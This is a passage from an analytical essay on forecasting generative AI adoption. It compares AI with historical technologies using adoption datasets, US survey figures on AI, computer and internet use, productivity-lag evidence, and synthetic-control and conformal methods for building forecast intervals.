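CHAT's figures stop in 2003. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo (2026), economists at the World Intellectual Property Organization, extend part of it in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, which combines 25 older technologies with electric cars, solar power, wind power and three generations of mobile network. For the mobile networks, they count the people who live within range of a signal, whether or not they use it. They also estimated when each technology arrived in each country, but only 57% of the estimates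 were both plausible and precise. They judged an estimate implausible if it put a technology's arrival more than ten years before its invention.

A newer collection, *Comprehensive national-level technology adoption dataset (1720-2022)* (Tankwa, 2025), merges 32 earlier ones. It covers 292 territories and lists the year and country of each invention, which helps with dating. Good coverage is still scarce. *Technological progress at national level* (Tankwa, Vasquez Bassat and colleagues, 2025) used just 27 technology datasets that had enough data across both years and regions.

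### Costs, households and text

The Performance Curve Database records what technologies cost rather than who uses them. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used it to study inflation-adjusted unit costs and annual production for 62 technologies. They included only series that had at least ten consecutive years of data and whose unit kept the same function throughout. Each series starts with the earliest available figures, which may come long after the technology was introduced, as they do for beer.

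Our World in Data's *The cost of 66 different technologies over time* (2023) offers a similar collection, taken mostly from the same database, but its figures end in 2013. *How Well Do Experience Curves Predict Technological Progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2018) uses data on both costs and production experience for 51 products and technologies. Series like these could help forecast the price of AI if someone can define a unit of it. Nagy and colleagues point out that a modern transistor may perform quite differently from an early one, and a thousand words from a 2022 chatbot are even less comparable with a thousand words from a 2026 agent.

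Household surveys are the easiest records to compare with surveys of AI use. Our World in Data's *Technology Diffusion* combines many sources on the United States. DataHub, a site that republishes public data, has extracted seven of the dataset's series and put them on a scale from 0 to 100%. Comparisons with these series still need care, because a family shares one landline but each member may carry a smartphone. If one person in a family of four uses a chatbot, a survey of households counts the whole family as adopters, while a survey of individuals counts one of the four.

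*The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani et al., 2025) uses text instead of official statistics. It finds phrases for new technologies in patents and tracks them through job advertisements and companies' earnings calls. This method can detect a technology before any statistical office counts it, and it treats every technology the same way. But it measures hiring and talk, and executives may talk about AI to impress investors. Comparable texts don't exist for the years when factories adopted electricity, so the method can compare AI only with recent technologies.

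| Collection | Technologies | Places | Period | Version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HATCH | 130 with usable national series | 228 countries | Launches from 1743 to 2011 | 1.5, with a newer release available |
| CHAT | 104 | 161 countries | About 1800 to 2003 | 2009 |
| Fink and colleagues | 31 | 139 countries | Newest series run to 2023 | 2026 |
| Performance Curve Database | 62 | Mostly industry-wide | 10 to 39 years per technology | As used in 2013 |
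| DataHub's household series | 7 | United States | Telephone to smartphone | Based on Our World in Data, which last detailed an update in July 2019 |

The table lists the HATCH version that Greene and colleagues extended for their 2026 study. The repository page, *Historical Adoption of Technologies (HATCH) Dataset* (2023), links to the newer release.

### Preparing the series

Before fitting any weights, a forecaster has to make the donors comparable, starting with the outcome. HATCH has one measure for each technology, which may be market share, annual production, capacity or the number of units. Greene and colleagues could still compare technologies by steepness, which has no units. But a composite forecasts a level, and an average of tonnes of ammonia and numbers of telephones is meaningless. The forecaster therefore has to choose one outcome, such as the share of households that own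 or use the technology, and drop any donor that lacks data on it.

Counts must also be divided by population, and even then they can be ambiguous. Forty computers per 100 people could mean that 40 people have one each or that 20 people have two. Comin and Hobijn call the share of potential users who have adopted a technology its *extensive* measure. Their *intensive* measures also reflect how much each adopter uses. For AI, the share of people who use a chatbot is an extensive measure, and the number of messages per person is an intensive one.

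Comin and Hobijn describe how to make intensive measures comparable by dividing them by population, taking logs, and removing each technology's average path across countries. The last step is useful for studying why one country adopts a technology faster than another. A forecaster of AI should leave it out, because the donors are meant to supply that average path.

The ceiling is harder to deal with. A share of households can't exceed 100%, but quantities measured in tonnes or kilowatt-hours have no such limit, so researchers usually estimate the final level by fitting an S-curve. *A brief exploration of S-curves* (Wagenvoort, 2026) identifies biases in the standard ways of doing this. Dividing each donor by its final level makes the donors look more alike, but putting AI on that scale requires assuming a final level for AI.

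Many old technologies also declined once something better replaced them. Comin and Hobijn suggest several places to end a technology's data series, including the year in which its use peaked in each country. Ending at the peak works for studying growth, but a composite built from series that all end there cannot forecast a decline.

Finally, each donor needs a launch date. The personal computer shows how much the choice matters. In its first count, in 1984, the US Census Bureau found a computer in 8% of households. The share rose to 15% in 1989, 23% in 1993 and 37% in 1997. The table applies three possible launch dates to those figures.

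| Launch event | Year | Age when 8% of households had one | Share of households at age 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention date used by Fink and colleagues | 1973 | 11 | 15% |
| First mass-market machines, such as the Apple II | 1977 | 7 | 23% |
| IBM PC | 1981 | 3 | 37% |

Changing the launch date shifts the curve sideways but keeps its shape, so it doesn't affect a study of steepness. But the level at age 16, which a synthetic control would use, more than doubles between the earliest date and the latest. If the launch is dated to 1973 or 1977, there is also no data to match for the computer's first four years, because the Census Bureau had not yet begun counting.

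Dating from the first mass-market launch, as in the definition of technology age, gives 1977. The forecaster must use the same rule for AI as for the donors. Fink and colleagues date electric cars from a General Motors prototype of 1973, although their figures begin in 2010. AI would be decades old if it were also dated from its first prototype. Dating the donors from their prototypes and AI from the release of ChatGPT would make AI look much faster than its predecessors even if it wasn't.

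### Missing failures

Greene and colleagues acknowledge that HATCH favours successful technologies, because it includes only those with public adoption data. The entry rules add to this bias. A product that disappeared after six years can't supply the ten annual data points needed to enter either their study or that of Nagy and colleagues. Nagy and colleagues also remark that production rarely falls significantly in their database, which we would expect if failures were missing.

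Suppose ten recorded technologies had reached an average of 50% of households 20 years after their introduction, and ten unrecorded failures had reached an average of 2%. The average for all 20 would be 26%, about half the recorded average. This example overstates the bias for AI, which has already spread much further than most failed products ever did. The missing cases that matter for AI are technologies that spread quickly and then faded, as citizens' band radio did in the United States after its 1970s craze. If they are left out, the only donors that match AI's fast start will be technologies that kept growing, and the forecast will show AI growing too.

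The record may also favor different kinds of technology in different periods. Greene and colleagues warn that the older technologies in HATCH may be more complex and radical than the newer ones, because digital records now make it easy to track minor products. Podcasting has a series, for example, but most minor products of the 1840s probably left none. Some of the apparent acceleration in the spread of technologies could therefore come from comparing major older technologies, such as railways, with minor recent ones, such as podcasting. If AI is closer to railways in complexity and radicalness, recent donors will make its forecast spread too fast.

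### Nuclear weapons and the internet

HATCH includes nuclear weapons, but no measure of their adoption is comparable to the share of people who use the internet, which has a much clearer meaning. Nine states have nuclear weapons today. Adoption is about 5% if measured as the share of United Nations members that have them, nearly 50% as the share of the world's people who live in those states, and zero as the share of households that own them.

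The number of nuclear warheads worldwide peaked at about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and has since fallen by more than four fifths, while the number of nuclear-armed states has grown. Neither count followed the pattern of household adoption, which levels off once nearly everyone who wants the product has it. Treaties, the difficulty of making fissile material, and protection by nuclear-armed allies kept the number of nuclear-armed states low.

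Spending as a share of national output could serve as a common measure for nuclear weapons and the internet, since governments and companies have paid for each. But spending measures effort, and a country can spend heavily on a technology that changes little. A forecaster could instead use nuclear weapons as a donor only for questions about governments, such as how many states acquire a capability, and not for forecasts of household use. The internet would be a poor donor for those questions about governments, so the two would never appear in the same composite.

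Greene and colleagues also recorded ten characteristics for each technology, but none covers accidents, deaths, military advantage or legal restrictions. They explain that collecting each technology's policies isn't feasible for thousands of series. Someone would have to score state control by hand, as in the invented example of AI and its three donors. The score would depend on the year, because governments regulated cars far more heavily in 1970 than in 1900. Harms would be even harder to score, since road deaths, reactor accidents and online fraud have no common unit.

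### How many donors remain

Suppose the pool admits only general-purpose or strategic technologies, where strategic means important to military power. On a strict reading, CHAT's three general-purpose technologies and nuclear weapons make four donors. HATCH allows a more generous list:

- **General-purpose:** electricity, railways, steamships, cars, the telegraph, telephones, mobile phones, computers and the internet.
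- **Strategic:** nuclear weapons, nuclear energy, jet aircraft and objects launched into space.

Someone else might add radio or remove steamships, but the total would stay close to 13. These technologies are also far from independent, since five belong to one line of development in communications and computing, and by a rough count all 13 come from about six such lines. If the outcome has to be the share of American households with the technology, only electricity, cars, telephones, mobile phones, computers and the internet remain, which excludes every strategic technology.

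Using each country's record as a separate donor would add series without adding technologies. Fink and colleagues found that differences between technologies alone explained 58% of the variation in how late countries adopted them, while differences between countries alone explained 28%. A forecaster can therefore learn much more about electricity from its records in 70 countries than about how the next technology will spread.

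With so few donors, a forecaster can't formally show that AI is historically abnormal. The usual check is a *placebo test*, in which the forecaster applies the same procedure to each donor to see how large the errors normally are. With 13 donors, AI would have a one in 14 (7%) chance of producing the largest error even if it were an ordinary technology, and researchers conventionally require 5% or less. With six donors, the chance is 14%. Reaching 5% would take at least 19 donors, however far AI departed from its composite.

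The pool is even less useful for forecasting government control of AI. Nuclear weapons are the only donor on either list that states have kept almost entirely to themselves. They were also expensive, secret, hard to make and immensely destructive, and a single case can't show which of those features made control possible. AI has only some of them, so the record isn't enough to determine whether governments could control it in the same way.

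## How does generative AI compare with earlier technologies at the same age?

Surveys of use offer the most direct comparison between generative AI and two of its likely donors, the personal computer and the internet. Economists based one survey of AI use on questions that the US government had asked about computers since 1984. The survey's results are detailed enough to build a small composite for AI from real figures.

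### The same questions, 40 years apart

Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024), in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, added questions on AI to the Real-Time Population Survey, an online survey of about 5,000 Americans aged 18 to 64. They weight the answers to match the Current Population Survey, the government's monthly survey of the labour force. In 1984 the government asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Bick, Blandin and Deming define generative AI, name ChatGPT, Gemini and Midjourney as examples, and ask "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They ask separately about use outside work, and count anyone who answers yes to either question as a user.

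People who answer online surveys may be unusually keen on technology, so Bick and colleagues checked their results against a Pew Research Center survey that drew its sample from postal addresses and included people without internet access. In Pew's survey, 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. The figure in the online survey was 29%, but that survey was taken six to nine months later.

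In August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT's release, 39.4% of survey respondents used generative AI. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) compares this with about 20% for the internet after two years and 20% for computers after three. It dates the internet from April 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic, and computers from the release of the IBM PC in August 1981. The internet took about five years to reach the same level as AI, and computers took about 12.

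Nearly all of AI's lead over the computer came from use outside work. Bick and colleagues combined their August and November 2024 surveys and found that 27% of workers used AI for their job, compared with 25% who used a computer in 1984. Outside work, the figures were 34% for AI and 5% for computers. They suggest cost as a likely reason, because computers were expensive and many AI products are free. At work, AI users also resembled early computer users in education and age. The main difference was that men used AI more than women, while women had used computers more than men because so many secretaries used them.

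### Bringing the figures up to date

The share of adults using generative AI was 54.6% in August 2025 and 39.4% a year earlier, but these figures aren't comparable. The early surveys began by asking whether people had heard of generative AI, and anyone who said no skipped the other questions. In August 2025, Bick and colleagues randomly gave some respondents a version without that opening question. In this group, 88% had heard of generative AI, compared with 80% of the group given the old version. Some people may have said no because they guessed it would shorten the survey.

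The economists then reweighted the 2024 results, which raised them by five to six percentage points. Growth over the year was therefore about 10 points rather than 15. The revised figures are also better to compare with those from 1984, when the government asked about computer use directly.

The St. Louis Fed publishes the revised results as two quarterly series, *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*.

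| Survey | Adults who use generative AI | Workers who use it for their job |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 44.6% | 33.3% |
| November 2024 | 46.3% | 31.0% |
| August 2025 | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| November 2025 | 55.9% | 40.7% |
| May 2026 | 61.8% | 45.2% |

AI use at work is now well above the 25% that computer use had reached at age three. Economists still often describe AI as spreading through workplaces about as fast as the computer did, and the St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* (July 2026) repeated the comparison. The comparison was fair for the figures first published in 2024.

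### Why other surveys disagree

Published figures for AI use at work in the United States range from 18% to 78%, largely because the surveys count different things.

| Survey | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's business survey | 18% (December 2025) | Firms that use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | 45% (May 2026) | Workers who use generative AI for their job |
| Gallup | 50% (February 2026) | Employees who use AI in their role |
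| Survey of Business Uncertainty | 78% (November 2025) | Share of the workforce employed at firms that use AI |

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) attributes most of the gap between the business surveys to firm size. About 57% of American firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with at least 250 employ more than half of the workforce and are the most likely to use AI. If nine firms with five employees each don't use AI and one firm with 255 employees does, only 10% of the firms use AI, but 85% of the workers are employed at a firm that does. Many of those workers may never use it, so Allen treats the 78% as an upper bound on access to AI at work.

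Survey wording also affects the reported adoption rate. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services", which could leave out a firm that used it only for marketing or accounts. It now asks about use in any business function. Among manufacturers, the reported rate rose by 159% between the old question and the new one, so a forecaster can't treat the results as one series. On the old question, the rate for all firms had grown by 68% in a year.

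Gallup asks about artificial intelligence in general and offers answers that range from daily to less than once a year, according to EMARKETER's *Frequency of AI Use Among US Employees, Q2 2023-Q3 2025* (2025). Its question is broader than one about generative AI, which may explain some of the difference from the Real-Time Population Survey. The two surveys found similar rates of daily use. Gallup's February survey found 13%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce*, and the Real-Time Population Survey found 12% three months earlier.

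The surveys also differ on the trend. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*, a monitor last updated in November 2026, tracks three surveys of workers. Two show AI use at work rising towards 50%, but the third, by Jonathan Hartley and colleagues, shows a recent fall. The monitor's latest figure for overall use is still the 62% from May 2026.

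Much of this use is light. According to the Stanford monitor, nearly 90% of users use generative AI every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow". In four out of five occupations, more than 20% of workers use generative AI, but no single task has a usage rate above 70%. The average user at work spends no more hours a week on it than in late 2024, so growth in use at work has come from new users.

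### A composite for overall use

Bick and colleagues compare generative AI, the internet and the computer by age but don't weight them. Adding donor weights takes only a few more figures. In May 2026 generative AI was three and a half years old and had reached 62% of adults under 65. At the same age, the internet had reached about 30% and the computer about 21%, based on linear interpolation between the published figures.

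No weighted average of 21% and 30% can reach AI's 62%, so AI lies outside the donors' convex hull. The closest permitted composite puts all the weight on the internet and still falls 32 points short. Because the internet reached 60% at age seven, this composite forecasts 60% for AI in late 2029, a level AI had already passed by May 2026.

Relaxing the rules on the weights still gives an impossible forecast. Weights of about 4.6 on the internet and −3.6 on the computer match AI exactly. At age 20, when the internet had reached 75% and the computer 66%, the same weights give an AI forecast of 107% of adults. Adding the 32-point gap to the all-internet composite also gives 107%.

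Generative AI adoption grew by about 10 percentage points a year between August 2024 and May 2026. Internet adoption grew about as fast between ages five and seven, when it rose from 40% to 60%. This suggests that AI's recent path resembles the internet's, except that AI reached this stage at an age just under four years younger. Existing devices and networks could explain this head start.

Shifting the internet's curve by four years is a simple form of time warping, and it produces a forecast that could soon prove wrong. The internet's growth slowed sharply after age seven, averaging just over one percentage point a year until age 20. If AI keeps following the shifted curve, its growth should slow in the same way from about the middle of 2026, leaving it between 60% and 75% at age ten. But the match covers less than two years and a single donor, and AI's record does not yet show such a slowdown.

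### Changing the launch date or the definition of use

Dating AI from the commercial release of GPT-3 in June 2020 makes it almost six years old in May 2026. At that age, the internet had reached about 49% of people and the computer about 26%. GPT-3 was a product for software developers, so this date is used only to test how much the comparison depends on the choice of launch date. The table applies both launch dates to three definitions of use. The weekly and daily figures for AI are estimates, calculated by applying the Stanford monitor's proportions to the 62%.

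| AI use counted as | Share of adults, May 2026 | Launch in 2022 (donors at 21% and 30%) | Launch in 2020 (donors at 26% and 49%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 62% | Above both donors | Above both donors |
| Weekly | About 55% | Above both donors | Above both donors |
| Daily | About 15% | Below both donors | Below both donors |

None of the six combinations gives a composite that matches AI. Using the earlier launch date narrows the gap for weekly use from about 25 points to about 6, but switching from weekly to daily use moves AI from above both donors to below them. The daily comparison is biased against AI because it compares daily AI use with any use of the internet or a computer. These surveys don't show how many people used the internet daily in 1998.

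The computer's launch date also matters. If it is the Apple II's release in 1977, the computer was three and a half years old in late 1980, before the government began measuring its use. If 5% of adults had used one then, daily AI use, at 15%, would fall between the rates for the two donors, the computer and the internet, and the composite would be about 0.4 internet and 0.6 computer. These weights would depend almost entirely on the assumed 5%.

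### A composite for use at work

For use at work, a composite was possible with the figures first published for 2024. AI stood at 26.5%, compared with 25% for the computer at the same age. The internet had no comparable figure at that age, so the composite was the computer alone, which missed AI's figure by 1.5 points.

Although AI use closely matched computer use at the same age, the computer's later growth would have been a poor forecast of AI's over the next 18 months. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2001* (2002) reports that 53.5% of workers used a computer at work, an average gain of 1.7 points a year since 1984. At that rate, a forecaster in November 2024 would have predicted about 29% for AI in May 2026. The survey found 45%, or roughly 40% after subtracting the five or six points that the new question order adds.

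The result at age three again depends on how often someone must use AI to count as a user. Allen reports all three frequencies of use for November 2025, when AI had just turned three. The computer was the same age in October 1984. If AI's launch is dated to 2020 instead, AI was over five in November 2025. Linear interpolation between 1984 and 2001 puts the computer's level at that age at about 29%.

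| AI use at work, November 2025 | Share of workers | Compared with the computer, launch in 2022 | Compared with the computer, launch in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 40.7% | 16 points above | 12 points above |
| At least once in the past week | 35.2% | 10 points above | 6 points above |
| Daily in the past week | 12% | 13 points below | 17 points below |

Moving AI's launch date by more than two years changes the gap by about 4 points, while counting only daily use instead of any use changes it by 29. The government's 1984 question didn't mention frequency. It asked about "a computer", not a personal computer, so a clerk at a mainframe terminal could answer yes. People who used a computer for their job in 1984 probably used it often, since few employers would have bought such expensive equipment for occasional use. If so, weekly or daily AI use is the better comparison, and AI's lead at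 work is either smaller than the headline figures suggest or nonexistent.

One combination of choices does give a blend of two donors, the internet and the computer. In September 2001, about six years after the internet's launch, roughly 40% of American workers used the internet or e-mail on the job. About 30% had used a computer when that technology was the same age. Weekly AI use at work was 39.2% in May 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. If AI is dated from 2020, it was also about six years old then, and a composite of roughly 0.9 internet and 0.1 computer matches its rate of use.

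This match is fragile because "two in five" is a rounded figure. If the true share was 38%, AI would again be above both donors. The composite also needs later figures for the internet at work to produce a forecast, and the long series that Bick and colleagues use don't separate work from other use. A forecaster building a composite for AI at work therefore has a long record for one donor and almost none for the other.

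### How long productivity gains took

Adoption and productivity need separate composites because earlier technologies spread long before they raised output per worker. The economic historian Paul David documented this delay for electricity in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share passed half only around 1920, and manufacturing productivity surged over the next decade, about 40 years after the first stations opened. Rearranging the factories took time, and many owners waited to electrify until their old equipment wore out.

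Computers took less time to raise productivity, though economists had begun to wonder whether they ever would. In 1987 Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. American productivity growth picked up in the mid-1990s, about 14 years after the IBM PC and 18 after the Apple II. The St. Louis Fed's *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that output per hour rose by 88% in the United States between 1995 and 2025, but by only 30% in the euro area. Earlier research linked the divergence to faster and more effective adoption of computers and software by American firms.

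Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed the *productivity J-curve* as an explanation for such delays. A firm that adopts a major technology must also train its workers and reorganise their work. This effort creates something valuable, but official statistics mostly don't count it as output. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who make 100 units a year, and it assigns 10 of them to redesign the process. Output falls to 90, so measured productivity drops by 10%. When the 10 return to their usual work, the new process lets the firm make 115 units. Measured productivity then rises by 28%, although the real improvement over the starting point is 15%.

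*Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's estimate that firms spend $9 or $10 on hidden, intangible investments for every dollar they put into equipment and software. Weak productivity figures in AI's early years are therefore equally compatible with large gains later and with no gains at all, so forecasters can't use the J-curve to determine which to expect.

Electricity's productivity surge took about 40 years to arrive and the computer's about 14, so a composite of the two depends heavily on their weights. Equal weights give 27 years and put AI's surge around 2050, while weighting the computer at 0.9 gives about 17 years, or 2039. Two donors are too few to show which weights are right, and no weighted average of these delays can put the surge before 2036.

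### Has AI already raised productivity?

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that AI may raise productivity sooner than earlier technologies did. The St. Louis Fed article, by Bick, Blandin, Deming and two co-authors, compares AI use across American industries with their productivity growth from late 2022 to the third quarter of 2025, measured relative to each industry's pre-pandemic trend. Industries where AI use was 10 percentage points higher had 2.9 percentage points more cumulative growth. European data showed similar patterns, and the economists found no clear link between AI use and employment in either place.

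The researchers state that the estimates are not causal. Industries that were already improving for other reasons may also have been quicker to adopt AI. Similar results from Europe make coincidence less likely, but the same explanation could apply there too.

The relationship also seems too large to be entirely the effect of AI. In August 2025, 37% of American workers used AI for their job. If every 10 percentage points of use added 2.9 percentage points of growth, AI would have raised productivity by about 11% in less than three years. Even at 2.7% a year, Brynjolfsson's estimate for 2025, total productivity growth over the period would have been under 8%, so productivity would have had to fall without AI.

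Workers' own estimates imply a much smaller effect. AI users in the survey estimate how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In the quarterly series *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, the saving across all workers rises from 1.4% of work hours in late 2024 to 2.2% in the spring of 2026. In August 2025 it was 1.7%, about a sixth of the 11% implied by the industry comparison. Saved time raises output only if people use it for more work, and users may overestimate or underestimate how much they save.

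Executives have noticed even less. Wells describes a survey of nearly 6,000 of them in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, in which almost 70% of firms used AI but 89% reported no effect on productivity. A smaller May 2026 survey of firms around St. Louis found that 25% were only testing AI, and that in another 34% only a small share of employees used it regularly. Both results fit the flat early part of a J-curve.

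National statistics are harder to interpret. Official figures show that American productivity grew by 2.2% in 2025, compared with an average of 1.4% over the previous decade. Brynjolfsson thinks investment in AI may be starting to raise productivity. But productivity growth varies a lot from year to year, and the faster growth in 2025 could have other causes.

Economists have also forecast AI's effect on productivity by estimating which tasks AI can do and how much it would save on each, rather than by comparing it with past technologies. Wells cites two such estimates, a total gain of less than 0.55% over ten years from Daron Acemoglu and 1.5% by 2035 from Alexander Arnon. If either is right, AI's first decade will look much like the computer's, with wide use and little visible effect on productivity. But if Brynjolfsson is right, AI's gains began at about age three, which no weighted average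 of a 14-year delay and a 40-year delay could have predicted.

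## How wide should the forecast interval be?

The composite built from real survey figures forecast that 60% of American adults would use AI in late 2029, but AI use had already passed that level by May 2026. A published forecast like this should include an interval, a range with a stated chance of containing the true figure.

Researchers usually build forecast intervals from a standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary if they drew new samples from the same population. That is hard to apply here, because there is only one AI and the donors aren't a random sample either. Abadie notes that the Basque study used every Spanish region, so the regions weren't drawn from a larger population, and a pool of major technologies is much the same.

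A standard error would also make the interval too narrow, because it measures uncertainty about the donors' average, not about a single new technology. Suppose nine technologies had reached an average of 42% of households at age ten, with a standard deviation of 12 points. The standard error of that average is 12/√9, or 4 points. But a single new technology would typically differ from the average by √(12² + 4²), or about 12.6 points. Adding donors reduces the standard error but not the spread among technologies. For this reason *scpi* (2022), which describes a software package for synthetic controls, uses *prediction intervals*, which are meant to contain one future observation. Confidence intervals are for fixed quantities such as an average.

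### The placebo test

The placebo test, described earlier, runs the same procedure on every donor, building each one's composite from the other cases. For case $j$, the typical miss over a stretch of $n$ years is

$$R_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\big(Y_{jt}-\hat Y_{jt}\big)^2}$$

where $Y_{jt}$ is the real outcome and $\hat Y_{jt}$ the composite's. Some donors are hard to match even in the matching window, and their later errors will be large for that reason alone. The test therefore ranks the cases by a ratio:

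$$r_j=\frac{R_j\text{ in the later years}}{R_j\text{ in the matching window}},\qquad p=\frac{\text{number of cases with } r_j\ge r_1}{J+1}$$

Case 1, the target, counts as one of the $J+1$ cases. Suppose a composite matches AI to within 1 point in its first four years and later misses by 12, so the ratio of later error to early error is 12. If one of nine donors has a ratio at least that large, the p-value is 2/10, meaning that an ordinary technology would have a ratio this large one time in five.

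The count behind the p-value always includes the target itself, so with $J$ analogues the p-value can't fall below $1/(J+1)$. That minimum is 0.25 with three analogues, 0.10 with nine, and 0.05 with 19. In the German study, which had 16 donors, it was 0.059. Abadie suggests counting only errors in one direction when the researcher expects an effect in that direction, which can make a real effect much easier to detect but doesn't change the minimum.

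The ratio of later error to matching error is unreliable when the matching window is short. With four observations, one donor's composite may fit to within 0.1 points by luck and another's to within 1 point. If both later miss by 10 points, their ratios are 100 and 10, a difference due mostly to luck in the matching window.

### From ranked errors to an interval

The placebo test needs the target's later years, which a forecaster of AI doesn't have. But the donors' errors can still supply a margin in advance, by a method called *conformal prediction*:

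1. Remove one donor from the pool and fit a composite to its first four years using the others.
2. Forecast its level at age ten and record the size of the error.
3. Repeat for every donor and sort the errors from smallest to largest.
4. For coverage of $1-\alpha$, take the error at position $(J+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, as the margin on either side of the AI forecast.

Suppose nine donors give errors of 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 15, 19 and 28 percentage points, and the composite forecast for AI at age ten is 42% of households, as before.

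| Coverage | Position in the ranking | Margin | Interval for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5th | 9 points | 33% to 51% |
| 80% | 8th | 19 points | 23% to 61% |
| 90% | 9th (the largest) | 28 points | 14% to 70% |
| 95% | 10th (doesn't exist) | None | 0% to 100% |

The reasoning is the same as in the placebo test. There will eventually be ten errors, nine from the donors and one from AI. If AI is an ordinary member of the group, its error is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth, so there is a 90% chance that it won't be the largest. The calculation doesn't require the errors to follow a bell curve or the composite to be a good model. A bad model produces large errors and therefore a wide interval. The 90% figure is only approximate, because AI's composite can draw on nine donors and each hindcast on eight.

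The 90% margin depends on a single technology, the one with the largest error among the nine donors. If that error had been 45 points instead of 28, the interval would run from 0% to 87%. The 90% is also an average over all the sets of nine donors that could have been available. If technologies were independent draws from one population, the chance that the largest of nine errors covers less than a share $c$ of new cases would be $c^9$. The 90% interval would then have about a 10% chance of covering less than 77% of new cases.

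Related donors reduce coverage further. If several of nine technologies are computers or networks, the nine may carry only as much information as six independent ones. An interval set by the largest error would then have about 6/7, or 86%, coverage.

### Is AI exchangeable with its donors?

This method assumes *exchangeability*, which means that someone shown the ten errors without labels would have no reason to think any particular one belonged to AI. The technologies can differ, as long as there is no reason beforehand to expect AI to be harder to forecast.

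In policy studies, exchangeability would hold if the policy had been assigned to a unit at random. Abadie calls this improbable for states and countries, and in some studies it is hard even to imagine another unit receiving the policy. His example is German reunification, since France had no country to reunify with.

People want a forecast for AI partly because it looks unprecedented, which is a reason to expect an unusually large error. The donors were chosen because they succeeded and left good records, which probably makes them easier to forecast from one another. The early data also suggest a larger error for AI, since no permitted blend of the internet and the computer could match its overall use.

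Firpo and Possebom (2018), in *Synthetic Control Method*, offer a way to find out how much this matters. They replace the equal chances in the placebo test with unequal ones governed by a parameter, then change the parameter to see when the conclusion fails. Applied to the forecast, let AI be $k$ times as likely as each donor to have the largest error. With $J$ donors, the margin set by the largest donor error then covers AI with probability

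$$\frac{J}{J+k}$$

With nine donors, coverage is 90% when $k$ is 1, 82% when $k$ is 2, and 75% when $k$ is 3. Restoring 90% coverage at $k=3$ would take 27 donors. No data can determine $k$ for a single technology, but a forecaster can publish these figures and let readers choose $k$. Firpo and Possebom also build an interval from the placebo test by keeping every hypothetical effect that the test doesn't reject. In their simulations, the error ratio performed well as the test statistic.

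The forecaster can also widen the margin for targets that fit badly. To do this, they rank the donors' error ratios instead of their errors, take the ratio at the same position, and multiply it by AI's own matching error. In the composite for overall use, AI's matching error was 32 points. Even a ratio of 2 would give a margin of 64 points, which is too wide to be useful but seems to reflect fairly how little we can learn about AI from this composite.

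### Comparing AI with its own past

Chernozhukov, Wüthrich and Zhu (2017), in *An Exact and Robust Conformal Inference Method for Counterfactual and Synthetic Controls*, avoid comparing the target with the donors' errors. They compare its later errors with its own earlier ones. They designed the method to test policy effects, but it works for a forecast too. To forecast adoption at age ten:

1. Guess a value, such as 50% of households.
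2. Add the guess to AI's four yearly figures as though someone had observed it, and fit the donor weights to all five.
3. Find the share of the five misses that are at least as large as the miss at age ten. This is the p-value.
4. For a 90% interval, keep the guess if the p-value is above 0.10, then try other guesses.

With five misses, the p-value is never below 0.20, so no guess is rejected and the 90% interval is the whole range from 0% to 100%. Four years can support at most an 80% interval. A 90% interval requires nine years and a 95% interval requires 19, the same as the numbers of donors required in the placebo test.

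Including the guess in the fit matters because weights fitted only to the matching years make the misses in those years artificially small, so an ordinary later miss looks large by comparison. In simulations with 50 donors and 19 matching years, Chernozhukov and colleagues found that leaving the guess out made the test reject true values much too often. The test worked better with the guess included and 19 years of data than with the guess left out and 99 years of data.

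The method's advantage is that it needs a good composite only for the target. If the misses are exchangeable over time, the p-value is valid even when the model is wrong or overfitted. If they aren't, the p-value is valid only if the shocks are *stationary*, meaning typically as large in one period as in another, and the window is long.

Early adoption data do not meet this condition. Adoption of the two hypothetical technologies with ceilings of 90% and 30% differs by less than 2 percentage points at age four but by 46 at age ten. An 80% interval based on forecast errors from AI's first four years could be only a few points wide, which would be too narrow for later years because adoption had little room to vary in the first four.

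Monthly figures don't solve the problem. When Chernozhukov and colleagues test an average over several periods, they divide the data into blocks of that length, and the number of blocks becomes the sample size. A forecaster with 48 months of data who wants the average for the next 12 has only five blocks, counting the one to be forecast.

They also recommend backdating as a check. Testing AI's fourth year against its first three gives a p-value of at least 0.25, so the check cannot reject the composite at the 10% level.

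### Error in the weights and error in the future

A composite can miss because its weights are wrong or because the target later departs from even the best weights. Cattaneo, Feng and Titiunik (2019), in *Prediction Intervals for Synthetic Control Methods*, measure these errors separately:

$$Y_{1T}-\hat Y_{1T}=\underbrace{\sum_j\big(w_j^{0}-\hat w_j\big)Y_{jT}}_{\text{error in the weights}}+\underbrace{e_T}_{\text{future error}}$$

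Here $\hat w_j$ are the fitted weights, and $w_j^0$ are the weights that would fit best on average without chance shocks to the target's early record. The future error $e_T$ includes new shocks and any failure of the blend to describe the target.

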